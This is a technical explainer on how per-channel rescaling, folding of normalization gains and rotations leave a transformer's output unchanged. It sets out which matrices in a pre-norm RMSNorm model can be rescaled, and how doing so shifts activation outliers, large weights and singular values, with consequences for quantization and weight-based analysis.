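# Per-channel rescaling in transformers: how outliers move between normalization gains, activations and weights, and which weight statistics survive

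## Channels, gains, outliers and singular values

A transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Almost all of its parameters are entries of weight matrices. Each matrix W is a linear layer that maps a vector x to y = Wx, and each coordinate of x is a *channel*. Column j of W multiplies only channel j, so doubling column j and halving the value of channel j leaves y unchanged. This is a *per-channel rescaling*, and it is *function-preserving*, meaning that the network's output stays the same for every input, up to rounding.

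Engineers use this freedom to compress models by shifting outliers to places where rounding does less damage. It is a nuisance for researchers who study a model through its weights, because a matrix's largest entry and singular values can change without changing what the model computes.

### The transformer block

The model turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. A stack of blocks then updates each token's vector, which is called the *residual stream*. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream.

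A sublayer does not take the stream in raw. It first normalizes it, and where that step sits matters. In the original transformer it came after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared this with the *pre-norm* arrangement, in which normalization comes first inside each branch:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm₁(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm₂(h′))

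One more normalization follows the last block, just before the prediction. Xiong and colleagues found that the older arrangement needs a slow learning-rate warm-up and that pre-norm models train well without one. Rescaling uses the fact that the output of Norm₁ goes only into the attention matrices and the output of Norm₂ goes only into the MLP.

Two versions of Norm are common. Writing ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, they are

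LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − mean(v)) / std(v) + β

RMSNorm(v) = γ ⊙ v / rms(v), where rms(v) = √((v₁² + … + v_d²)/d)

In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm because they suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little. It gave quality comparable to LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. The *gain* γ is a vector of learned multipliers, one per channel, that all start at 1. Multiplying all of v by ten also multiplies rms(v) by ten, so the output doesn't change. Multiplying a single channel by ten does change the output, because it changes rms(v), which divides every channel. Normalization thus removes the overall scale of the stream, and the gain then sets a scale for each channel.

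Attention uses four matrices. Three of them, the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, each multiply the normalized vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output matrix W_O then multiplies the weighted average of the values, and the result is added to the residual stream. Models run many such attention heads in parallel.

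The MLP in most recent models is gated:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), with SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Only the gate branch, not the up branch, goes through a nonlinear function. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared this form, SwiGLU, with the older two-matrix MLP at equal size and compute. Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the ReLU baseline. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but later models adopted SwiGLU, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026).

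Each block has seven matrices. Five of them (query, key, value, gate and up) multiply a normalized vector directly, as *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes. The output and down matrices multiply vectors computed within their own sublayer. The three MLP matrices (gate, up and down) hold most of the weights, 80.8% of the seven-matrix total in Llama-3-8B.

This plain block has remained in use. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds models from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 surprisingly alike in structure. Many newer open-weight models depart further from it. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes autumn 2026 releases of which some normalize both before and after each sublayer, some carry four residual streams, and some run the same layers twice. Llama-style decoders still appear alongside them, including a 33-billion-parameter coding model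 from October 2026.

### Rescaling a channel

Let S be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one per channel. Then

Wx = (WS)(S⁻¹x)

because S and S⁻¹ cancel. Take two channels, with x = (100, 1) and a matrix W whose rows are (0.1, 2) and (0.3, −1). The output is

(0.1·100 + 2·1, 0.3·100 − 1·1) = (12, 29)

With S = diag(10, 1), the input becomes (10, 1), the rows of the matrix become (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the output is still (10 + 2, 30 − 1) = (12, 29). The large activation has been divided by 10, and the first column of weights has been multiplied by 10.

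If x comes out of a normalization layer, its first entry can be divided by 10 without a separate operation by dividing the first entry of γ by 10. Every matrix that takes x as input must then have its first column multiplied by 10. *Folding* is the special case S = diag(γ), in which the weights absorb the whole gain and γ becomes 1 everywhere. *Migration* is rescaling meant to move large values from one tensor to another, usually from the activations to the weights. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) built a widely used compression method on it.

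An *activation outlier* is a channel whose activations are far larger than those of most other channels. Xiao and colleagues report that outliers in large language models are typically about 100 times as large, and that the same few channels are large for nearly every token. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one channel in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier at every position in the sequence. Removing this channel made the model fall into repetitive loops whatever the prompt. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly, so a channel's size is at best a rough guide to its importance.

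### Singular values and the random range

A matrix W maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and the lengths of the half-axes are the *singular values* of W. The singular value decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates or reflects the input without changing its length, the diagonal matrix Σ scales it along perpendicular axes by the singular values, and U rotates or reflects the result. The largest singular value is the most that W can multiply the length of any vector. If a singular value is near zero, W shrinks inputs along the corresponding direction to almost nothing.

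A large singular value means little until one knows how large singular values get by chance. Suppose an m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As the matrix grows, its singular values settle into the range

σ(√n − √m) to σ(√n + √m)

which is the Marchenko–Pastur range. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with σ = 0.02 it runs from 0 to 2.56. For a 1024 × 4096 matrix, the shape of the key matrix in Llama-3-8B, it runs from 0.64 to 1.92. An *outlier singular value* is one above the top of the range for a random matrix of the same size and variance.

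Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama matrices with the range predicted for random matrices. Query matrices had clear outliers in all three models, while attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the random prediction. They interpreted the outliers as a sign of learning and found some independent support for this. In matrices with outliers, the input directions associated with the outlying values tended to align with the main directions of variation in the layer's actual inputs. Directions associated with values inside the range overlapped far less with them.

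### Two kinds of weight outlier

An *entrywise outlier* is a single weight, or a column of weights, far larger than the rest of its matrix. Entrywise outliers and outlier singular values can each occur without the other, and two 16 × 16 matrices are enough to show this.

A 16 × 16 matrix with 4 in every diagonal position and 0 elsewhere has 16 entries much larger than the other 240, yet all its singular values equal 4. Its root-mean-square entry is 1, and the singular value range for a random matrix of that size and scale ends at 8, so none of its singular values exceed the range. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has the same sum of squares, and all its entries have the same size. But its rows are all the same up to sign, so the matrix responds to only one direction. Fifteen of its singular values are zero and the other is 16, twice the top of the random range.

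Trained matrices look more like noise plus another component. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, studied the effect of adding a matrix with a single nonzero singular value θ to a large random matrix. One big weight is such an addition. For an n × n random matrix with Gaussian entries of standard deviation σ, in the limit of large n, the largest singular value does not change until θ exceeds σ√n, which is half the largest singular value of the random matrix alone. Above that threshold, one singular value separates from the rest and lies at θ + σ²n/θ.

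In the 4096 × 4096 example, the threshold is 1.28. A single weight of 1.0 is fifty standard deviations out, so it is obvious in a list of entries, but it has no visible effect on the largest singular values. A single weight of 2.56 produces a singular value of about 3.2. An addition of the same strength spread evenly over the whole matrix also produces a singular value of about 3.2, but it changes each weight by only 0.000625, a thirty-second of a standard deviation, so inspecting individual entries would not reveal it.

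Real models contain entrywise outliers, and a few of them can greatly affect performance. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set to zero the handful of "super weights" that earlier work had located in several models. This raised OLMo-1B's perplexity on Wikipedia text 3,663-fold. In their scan, 80% of the top ten weights by magnitude were in down matrices. But removing weights chosen by size alone from five further models had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that high magnitude alone does not make a weight critical, and that the effect of removing it depends on the pattern of activation outliers in each model family.

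### Rounding with a shared scale

The main practical reason to care about large entries is *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A scale of its own for every number would save nothing, so a whole group shares one. In the simplest scheme the spacing between representable levels is

Δ = (largest absolute value in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits. With 4 bits the levels are the whole multiples of Δ from −7Δ to 7Δ.

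The largest value in the group 0.32, −0.41, 0.70, −0.18, 0.57 is 0.70, so Δ = 0.1 and the numbers round to 0.3, −0.4, 0.7, −0.2, 0.6, with no error above 0.03. Adding a sixth number, 7.0, raises Δ to 1, and the original five then round to 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The outlier has no rounding error, but the other five numbers lose nearly all the differences between them.

Jokar measures this damage with the *crest factor*, the largest absolute value in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. It is 1 when all the values have equal magnitude and can reach √G in a group of G numbers. Each doubling of the crest factor lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 decibels, roughly the same as losing one bit. In Jokar's example, sixteen values with one outlier have a crest factor of 3.7 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.2 decibels after 4-bit rounding. With a *rotation*, which mixes the channels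 but preserves lengths, the crest factor falls to 1.9 and the signal-to-noise ratio rises to 21.6 decibels.

Outliers cause the most rounding error in activations. Xiao and colleagues estimate that when a whole activation matrix shares one 8-bit scale and an outlier channel is a hundred times larger than an ordinary one, the ordinary channel can use only 2 or 3 of the 256 levels. A separate scale for each input channel would fix this, but fast matrix-multiplication hardware can apply scales only after summing over the input channels, which limits it to scales per token or per output channel. Rescaling avoids this limit by changing the values before they are rounded.

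A short notation records which numbers get how many bits, with W for weights and A for activations:

- W8A8: 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.
- W4A16: 4-bit weights, with activations left at 16 bits. This saves memory traffic, which is the bottleneck when a model generates text for one user at a time.
- W4A4: 4 bits for both, which also lets the multiplication itself run on faster low-precision hardware.

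An activation outlier does no harm to W4A16 rounding, which keeps activations at 16 bits. It is a serious problem in W4A4, which rounds activations to 4 bits as well, and moving the outlier into the weights may only make the weights hard to round instead.

### One function, many sets of weights

In the two-channel example, the rescaling left the function unchanged but raised the largest entry of W from 2 to 3 and its singular values from 2.24 and 0.31 to 3.19 and 2.19. The ratio between the singular values fell from about 7 to about 1.5, so W went from nearly flattening one direction to stretching all directions by broadly similar amounts.

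Rescaling can leave a model's function unchanged while changing both the large weights that Subramanian and colleagues ranked and the spectra that Staats and colleagues plotted. One remedy is to measure *invariants*, quantities with the same value in every rescaled version. Another is to agree on a *canonical form*, a single version such as the one with every gain folded into the weights, and measure only that. Both remedies are meant to separate the numbers that describe the function from those that depend on which of its many equivalent sets of weights is used.

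## Where a transformer can be rescaled channel by channel without changing its output

Multiplying a channel by c preserves a network's output only if the factor c reaches a later operation unchanged and is divided out there. Sums, weighted averages and matrix products pass on a common factor. Most nonlinear functions distort it, and normalization cancels it cleanly only if all channels have the same factor. These facts are enough to check each matrix in a transformer with a line or two of algebra. Row i of a matrix produces entry i of its output, and column j multiplies entry j of its input, so rows and columns must be checked separately.

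### Rescaling in ReLU networks

The idea predates the transformer. In a ReLU network the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) follows each layer, and for any positive c it satisfies ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, start from a network with a single neuron:

f(x) = u · ReLU(vx + w)

Multiplying v and w by a positive c and dividing u by c leaves the output unchanged, because the factor passes through ReLU and cancels. In a network of any size, the same holds for each neuron separately when its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c.

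Other activation functions allow less rescaling. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) recounts a 1992 result by Sussmann that, in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and no redundant units, the only changes to the weights that preserve the output are reordering the units and flipping their signs. Rescaling a unit would change the output because tanh levels off for large inputs, so doubling its input does not double its output.

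Rescaling matters in practice for ReLU networks. Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) showed that a badly unbalanced rescaling of the starting weights can make training go arbitrarily badly, even though the network computes the same function at the start. Dinh and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to challenge the claim that "flat" minima, around which the loss rises slowly, generalize better, because rescaling changes the flatness but not the function. Stock and colleagues (2019) looked for the rescaled version with the smallest weights to improve training, and Nagel and colleagues (2019) evened out the weight ranges of adjacent layers before quantizing them. Lebeurrier and colleagues choose a rescaling that brings gradient descent closer to an idealized path, which matched the baseline's accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs.

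Unlike with ReLU, multiplying the input of the activation functions in today's transformers by a positive factor doesn't multiply the output by the same factor. For example, doubling SiLU's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.73 to 1.76, not 1.46. Most of a transformer's exact rescalings come instead from pairs of tensors with only linear operations between them.

### Gains and the matrices that read them

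Write n(h) for the normalized stream before the gain acts, so that the sublayer's input is x = γ ⊙ n(h). For any diagonal matrix D with positive entries d_j,

W(γ ⊙ n(h)) = (WD)(D⁻¹γ ⊙ n(h))

W_Q, W_K and W_V all take the output of a block's first normalization as input. That normalization has only one gain vector to divide, so all three matrices must be rescaled by the same D. If only W_Q were rescaled, W_K and W_V would receive channel j at 1/d_j of its former size, and the output would change. W_gate and W_up likewise share a scaling vector, which divides the gain of the second normalization. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these sets as a single unit when shrinking channels during training. Each normalization's scaling vector is independent of the others, including that of the final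 normalization, whose output goes to the *output head*, the matrix that computes a score (a *logit*) for every possible next token.

Folding is the choice D = diag(γ). In code, as Jokar notes, every reading matrix must absorb the gain before the gain is reset to 1. Folding remains exact when some gains are zero or negative. A negative gain flips the sign of its column. A zero gain erases its column, which never affected the output, but the original column can't be recovered from the folded matrix.

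### Values and outputs

Within an attention head, W_O multiplies the weighted average Σ a_t v_t of the values v_t = W_V x_t, where the weights a_t depend only on the queries and keys. Multiplying row i of W_V by c therefore multiplies entry i of the average by c, and dividing column i of W_O by c restores the output. If the model has a value bias, its entry i must also be multiplied by c. The output bias does not change.

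Within an attention head, the value channels can be rescaled or even mixed without changing the output, because (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V for any invertible matrix M. Per-channel rescaling is the case in which M is diagonal and positive. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) uses output-preserving rescalings to test gradient-based importance scores and points out that this one does not depend on how the model encodes position.

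*Grouped-query attention* restricts the choice of scaling factors. It saves memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each row of W_V feeds four columns of W_O, one for each query head in the group. If a row of W_V is multiplied by some factor, all four columns must be divided by that same factor to keep the output unchanged.

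### Queries and keys

Multiplying row i of W_Q by c and dividing row i of W_K by c leaves each term q_i k_i of the attention score unchanged. Any query and key biases must be scaled by the same factors as their rows. If queries and keys entered the dot product unmodified, each channel i could be rescaled by its own factor.

Most recent models do something in between. *Rotary position embedding* (RoPE) groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The contribution of one pair to the score is then qᵀRk, where R rotates by an angle θ that depends on the distance between the tokens. Rescaling the two entries by C = diag(c₁, c₂) in the query and by C⁻¹ in the key replaces R by CRC⁻¹, whose rows are

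(cos θ, −(c₁/c₂) sin θ) and ((c₂/c₁) sin θ, cos θ)

This equals R for every θ only if c₁ = c₂, so RoPE leaves one free factor per pair of rows. Duersch and colleagues therefore keep or remove adjacent pairs as units. Some implementations pair neighbouring rows and others pair rows half a head apart, so anyone who rescales a real checkpoint has to check which pairing it uses.

In grouped-query attention, each key head serves every query head in its group, so the matching rows of all those query heads must also be scaled by the same factor. Kim uses a simpler version, with one factor for the whole group, which preserves the output under any pairing.

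Some recent models, including Qwen 3, use *query-key normalization*, which applies RMSNorm with learned gains to each head's query and key before the rotation. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the whole query, so scaling one row of W_Q changes every entry of the normalized query, and inversely scaling the matching row of W_K no longer compensates. Two other rescalings leave the output unchanged. The rows of one query head can all be scaled by the same factor, because the normalization removes it, so the overall size of that head's block of W_Q does not affect the function. An entry of the query gain can also be multiplied by a factor if the matching entry of the key gain is divided by it, again with equal factors within each rotary pair.

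### Up, gate and down

Channel j in the middle of a SwiGLU MLP has the value SiLU(g_j) · u_j, where g_j comes from row j of W_gate and u_j from row j of W_up. Column j of W_down multiplies it. Writing w_j for that column,

SiLU(g_j) · (c u_j) · (w_j / c) = SiLU(g_j) · u_j · w_j

so each row of W_up can trade freely with the matching column of W_down. Sweeney notes that a negative c works as well, because the factor never enters the nonlinear function.

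Scaling row j of W_gate by c also scales the input to SiLU, and SiLU(c g_j) is not c · SiLU(g_j), so the rows of W_gate can't be rescaled without changing the output. With ReLU in place of SiLU, they could be, because ReLU(c g_j) · u_j = c · ReLU(g_j) · u_j for c > 0, and dividing either row j of W_up or column j of W_down by c would cancel the factor.

The same test separates the older two-matrix MLPs by activation function. With ReLU, a row of the first matrix can be multiplied by a positive factor and the matching column of the second divided by it without changing the output, as in the original ReLU networks. This doesn't work with GELU, the smooth function used in BERT and GPT-2. A gated MLP therefore has more rescaling freedom than a plain GELU MLP, and the magnitudes in its up and down matrices are less informative.

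### Why the residual stream resists

It would be convenient to rescale the residual stream itself. Suppose channel j of the stream grows by d_j everywhere. The matrices that write to the stream are the embedding (the table that turns each token into its first vector), W_O and W_down, and row j of each would grow by d_j. Every gain that reads the stream would then shrink by d_j at entry j. The normalized input becomes

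D⁻¹γ ⊙ Dh / rms(Dh) = γ ⊙ h / rms(Dh)

The numerator is correct, but the denominator is off by a factor that depends on the token. With two channels and D = diag(2, 1), rescaling doubles the root mean square of h = (1, 0) and leaves that of h = (0, 1) unchanged. A fixed weight cannot correct both tokens, because one needs a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 1. Trying the coordinate vectors one at a time shows that rms(Dh) is a constant multiple of rms(h) for all h only if all the d_j are equal.

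Scaling every channel by the same factor leaves the output of a pre-norm model unchanged. Multiplying the embedding and every block's W_O and W_down by c multiplies the whole residual stream by c, and each normalization divides it out again. Because c is the same for the whole model, it can't be used to adjust individual channels.

The same denominator caused a problem for Duersch and colleagues, who wanted to shrink channels to zero and then delete them. The root mean square includes every channel, so suppressing one makes all the others jump. They had to replace the normalization with their own variant.

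Rescaling therefore cannot shrink a huge channel in the residual stream itself. It can shrink the channel only after normalization. Migrating outliers from activations to weights always refers to the activations that enter a weight matrix.

### Signed permutations and rotations

The denominator rules out stretching the stream's channels, but it does not object to changes that preserve length. Sweeney asked which of these a model tolerates while its gains remain explicit. Let G be an orthogonal matrix and replace the stream h by Gh throughout. The root mean square stays the same. What remains is to find a new gain vector γ′ whose normalization produces the rotated version of the old output:

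diag(γ′) G = G diag(γ)

Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives γ′_i G_ij = G_ij γ_j, so γ′_i must equal γ_j wherever G_ij is not zero. If all the γ_j are different, row i can have only one nonzero entry, and because G is orthogonal, that entry must be +1 or −1. So G can only reorder the channels and flip their signs, which makes it a *signed permutation*. The gains move with their channels but do not change sign.

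Two channels can mix only if their gains agree in every normalization on the stream, and a model has many of these, so the condition is weaker than it looks. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public checkpoints from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Individual layers contained ties, involving up to 345 channels, because stored numbers have limited precision. No pair of channels tied across all layers, so the theorem applies in full to all five checkpoints. The theorem covers changes of coordinates within a given architecture and does not establish that two networks with the same output must be related this way.

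Folding the gains sets γ = 1 everywhere, so the condition becomes G = G, which every orthogonal matrix satisfies. Each matrix W that reads from the residual stream becomes WGᵀ, each matrix W that writes to it becomes GW, and each bias b added to it becomes Gb. Rotation-based quantization methods rely on this fact, which Jokar traces to earlier work by Ashkboos and colleagues.

While the normalization gains are explicit, the channel axes are fixed up to reordering and sign. After folding, they are one choice from a continuous family, which has about 8.4 million dimensions for a stream of 4,096 channels. The largest entries of a folded matrix therefore depend on the choice of axes, but its singular values do not.

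Sweeney also tested the algebra numerically by randomly relabeling the channels of seven models, and flipping signs as well in those that use RMSNorm. No logit changed by more than 0.000128 in 32-bit arithmetic. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed logits by as much as 105.8.

### LayerNorm: the bias and the mean

LayerNorm's bias β is easy to fold:

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

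With full folding, the next layer's bias absorbs Wβ, and a layer without a bias needs a new one. If the gain is only partly folded, β_j is scaled by the same factor as γ_j. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the bias inside the normalization. It rewrites γ ⊙ n + β as γ ⊙ (n + β/γ), moves the outer γ into the next layer's weights and stores β/γ as the new bias, which requires every gain to be nonzero.

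LayerNorm's mean subtraction interferes with changes to the residual stream, but not with rescaling the gain, which acts afterwards. For example, flipping one sign in (1, 1) changes the mean from 1 to 0, which explains the GPT-2 result. By Sweeney's theorem, the only changes to the stream allowed under LayerNorm are reordering the channels and flipping all their signs together.

A pre-norm model can avoid this restriction because it can compute the same function without mean subtraction. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) move the subtraction into the weights of the linear layers that write to the residual stream. Subtracting the mean of each column from a layer's weight matrix, and the mean of the bias from the bias, ensures that every vector the layer produces has zero mean. A sum of zero-mean vectors also has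 zero mean, so once every branch that writes to the stream is centred, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give identical results. The method works backwards from each normalization through additions and constant factors until it reaches linear layers, and fails if it meets a nonlinear function or a concatenation first. Guo and colleagues report speedups of 2 to 12 percent with unchanged predictions.

The RMSNorm rules apply to a converted model. Independent sign flips and, after folding, rotations leave its output unchanged, although neither is true of the original LayerNorm model with the same outputs. Conversion also reveals a change unrelated to scale that leaves the original model's output the same. The same constant can be added to every entry of a column of W_O, because each later normalization subtracts the resulting shift.

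### Post-norm models and norms after a block

In a pre-norm block, the shortcut bypasses the normalization, so the gain affects only the sublayer. Post-norm models such as BERT normalize after each addition, so the normalized output feeds both the next matrices and the shortcut to the next addition. Dividing the gain by d_j and multiplying the columns of the next matrices by d_j compensates only in those matrices, and the shortcut still carries the rescaled values.

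Wei and colleagues repair the other by putting the gain on the shortcut. With x′ for the normalized vector without its gain, and MLP* for an MLP whose first matrix has absorbed γ, the next step becomes

Norm(γ ⊙ x′ + MLP*(x′))

which equals the original Norm(h′ + MLP(h′)), because h′ = γ ⊙ x′. The multiplication by γ has moved from the normalization to the shortcut, so the model does no extra work. But the shortcut has no weight matrix that could absorb the factor, and the model needs a stored vector there that the original architecture did not have. Code that folds gains the pre-norm way, without this factor, silently changes a post-norm model's output.

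Some recent models also normalize the output of a sublayer before adding it to the stream:

h′ = h + γ_post ⊙ n(W_O z)

where z is the vector that enters W_O. This gain has no partner. It cannot move back into the rows of W_O, since the normalization stands between them and would respond to the change. It cannot move forward either, because its output joins the stream. The matrix W_O as a whole, on the other hand, can take any positive factor without compensation. A plain learned multiplier on the output, with no normalization, is a different matter: δ ⊙ (W_O z) equals (diag(δ) W_O) z, so it trades freely with the rows of W_O. Duersch and colleagues add such multipliers to their blocks.

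### Tied embeddings and rounding

Many smaller models use one matrix as both the embedding and the output head. Folding the final gain into the head multiplies the head's columns by γ but must leave the embedding unchanged, so the folded model has to store the two separately. After a signed permutation, the embedding and head can still share one matrix because both change in the same way.

These identities hold exactly for real numbers, but computers round. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number and is exact unless it overflows or underflows. Other factors generally require rounding. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many models ship, one rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.4 percent, so it is better to fold in 32 bits, where the error is tiny. When Kim rescaled attention heads in one DistilBERT model by factors from 0.16 to 4.5,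 the largest change in any logit was 0.0000076, and no prediction changed.

Normalization contains a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Gains act after the division, so ε does not affect rescalings that move a factor between gains and weights. Rescaling the whole stream, or a head under query-key normalization, is exact only if ε is zero or changes to match. Kim therefore leaves such near-symmetries out of the main tests.

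### Folding in interpretability software

Researchers who study a model through its weights usually want the gains out of the way first. Libraries such as TransformerLens can rewrite a pre-norm model accordingly when they load it. For a LayerNorm model the steps are:

1. Add Wβ to the bias of every matrix that reads the normalization, and set β to 0.
2. Multiply the columns of those matrices by γ, and set γ to 1.
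3. Subtract from each row of those matrices its own mean. The normalized vector has zero mean, so this subtracts nothing from the output.
4. Centre the columns of the matrices that write to the stream, as Guo and colleagues do.
5. Move the value bias into the output bias. Attention weights add up to 1, so the value bias always contributes the same vector, W_O b_V.

An RMSNorm model needs only the multiplication by γ, plus the value-bias step if it has such a bias.

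Folding the normalization gains into the weights fixes only some of the scale factors that can vary without changing the model's output, so the folded model is not a canonical form. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks, 4,096 stream channels and 14,336 MLP channels per block. Folding fixes all 266,240 free scale factors from its 65 normalizations. It does not fix the 458,752 from the up-down pairs, the 32,768 from the value-output pairs or the 16,384 from the query-key pairs. Two thirds of the approximately 774,000 factors therefore remain free in the folded model, most of them in the MLP.

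### The rules matrix by matrix

The table applies to a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, RoPE, grouped-query attention and a SwiGLU MLP, without query-key normalization or norms after the sublayers. The embedding matrix is written with one column per token. "No" means no channel-by-channel choice of factors preserves the output.

| Matrix | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | No | No; they write to the stream |
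| W_Q | Yes, against the first gain; same factors as W_K and W_V | Yes, against rows of W_K; equal within a rotary pair and across a query group |
| W_K | Yes, against the first gain; same factors as W_Q and W_V | Yes, against rows of W_Q in every head of the group; equal within a rotary pair |
| W_V | Yes, against the first gain; same factors as W_Q and W_K | Yes, against columns of W_O, one per query head in the group |
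| W_O | Yes, against rows of W_V; equal across a query group | No; they write to the stream |
| W_gate | Yes, against the second gain; same factors as W_up | No with SiLU; with ReLU, yes, against rows of W_up or columns of W_down |
| W_up | Yes, against the second gain; same factors as W_gate | Yes, against columns of W_down |
| W_down | Yes, against rows of W_up | No; they write to the stream |
| Output head | Yes, against the final gain; requires a separate copy if tied to the embedding | No; each row gives one token's logit |

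## How rescaling changes large entries and singular values, compared with rotation

The matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has perpendicular columns of length √2, so both its singular values are √2. Multiplying column 1 by 3 gives the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The columns are still perpendicular, but the singular values are now 3√2 and √2.

The *stable rank* of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the square of its largest singular value. It equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero singular values are equal, and it approaches 1 when one of them dominates. Here it falls from 4/2 = 2 to 20/18 = 1.11. W now looks close to rank one, although the layer's output stays the same if channel 1 is divided by 3.

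We can instead rotate W by multiplying it on the right by the orthogonal matrix Q with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This changes every entry but leaves both singular values at √2. Rotating the rescaled matrix the same way also changes its entries but leaves its singular values at 3√2 and √2.

| Version | Rows | Largest entry | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2 |
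| W rotated | (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2 |
| Column 1 tripled | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 3 | 4.24, 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Column 1 tripled, then rotated | (2.83, 1.41), (1.41, 2.83) | 2.83 | 4.24, 1.41 | 1.11 |

With matching changes to the input, all four matrices give the same output.

### How far the singular values can move

Ostrowski proved the general limit in 1959, as Eisenstat and Ipsen, in *Relative Perturbation Results for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Diagonalisable Matrices*, recount. His theorem compares the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix A with those of DᵀAD. Put A = WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W, and D = S. Taking square roots gives

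min(s) · σᵢ(W) ≤ σᵢ(WS) ≤ max(s) · σᵢ(W)

where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value and s runs over the scaling factors. The tripled column reaches both ends of the bound at once, since one singular value grew by a factor of 3 and the other by a factor of 1.

The change is usually spread across the singular values. In the earlier two-channel example, scaling factors of 10 and 1 made the singular values grow by factors of about 1.4 and 7. For a square matrix with no zero singular values, the product of the growth factors equals the product of the scaling factors (here 10), because determinants multiply. The bound does not determine how that growth is divided among the singular values.

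If every factor lies within 5 percent of 1, no singular value moves by more than 5 percent. Singular vectors have less protection. Eisenstat and Ipsen give a bound that, for the input-side vectors of W, becomes

sin(angle) ≤ ‖I − S⁻²‖ / g + ‖I − S‖

The double bars stand for the largest absolute entry of a diagonal matrix. The relative gap g is the distance from the new squared singular value to the nearest old one other than its counterpart, divided by the new value. If the rescaling factors are within 5 percent of 1 and g is 1, the singular vector turns by at most about 9 degrees. But in the middle of the singular value range of a 4096 × 4096 random matrix, neighbouring squared singular values differ by only about a thousandth of their size. The bound then exceeds 1 and no longer limits the angle, so an individual singular vector there may turn by a large angle even under mild rescaling.

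### Choosing the spectrum of an orthogonal matrix

If W is orthogonal, then WᵀW = I and (WS)ᵀ(WS) = S², so the singular values of WS are the scaling factors. These factors can be any positive numbers, and the function stays the same as long as the preceding gain is multiplied by their inverses.

This is awkward for tail exponents. Some researchers fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues λ = σ² of WᵀW, assuming that the fraction above a value t falls as t^(−a), and compare networks by the fitted a. To give an orthogonal n × n matrix the exponent a, set

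s_j = (n/j)^(1/(2a)) for j = 1, …, n

For n = 4096, an exponent of 1 requires factors from 1 to 64, an exponent of 2 factors from 1 to 8, and an exponent of 4 factors from 1 to 2.8. A network can compute the same function with any of the three resulting matrices.

Trained matrices are not orthogonal, but Ostrowski's bound also holds with W and S exchanged. If W has at least as many rows as columns, σᵢ(WS) lies between sᵢσ_min(W) and sᵢσ_max(W), where sᵢ is the i-th largest scaling factor. For a random matrix of the shape of W_gate in Llama-3-8B, 14,336 × 4,096, these limits differ by a factor of 3.3, so a sufficiently long tail in the scaling factors largely determines the tail of the spectrum. For a square random matrix, the lower limit is close to zero, so the guarantee is much weaker.

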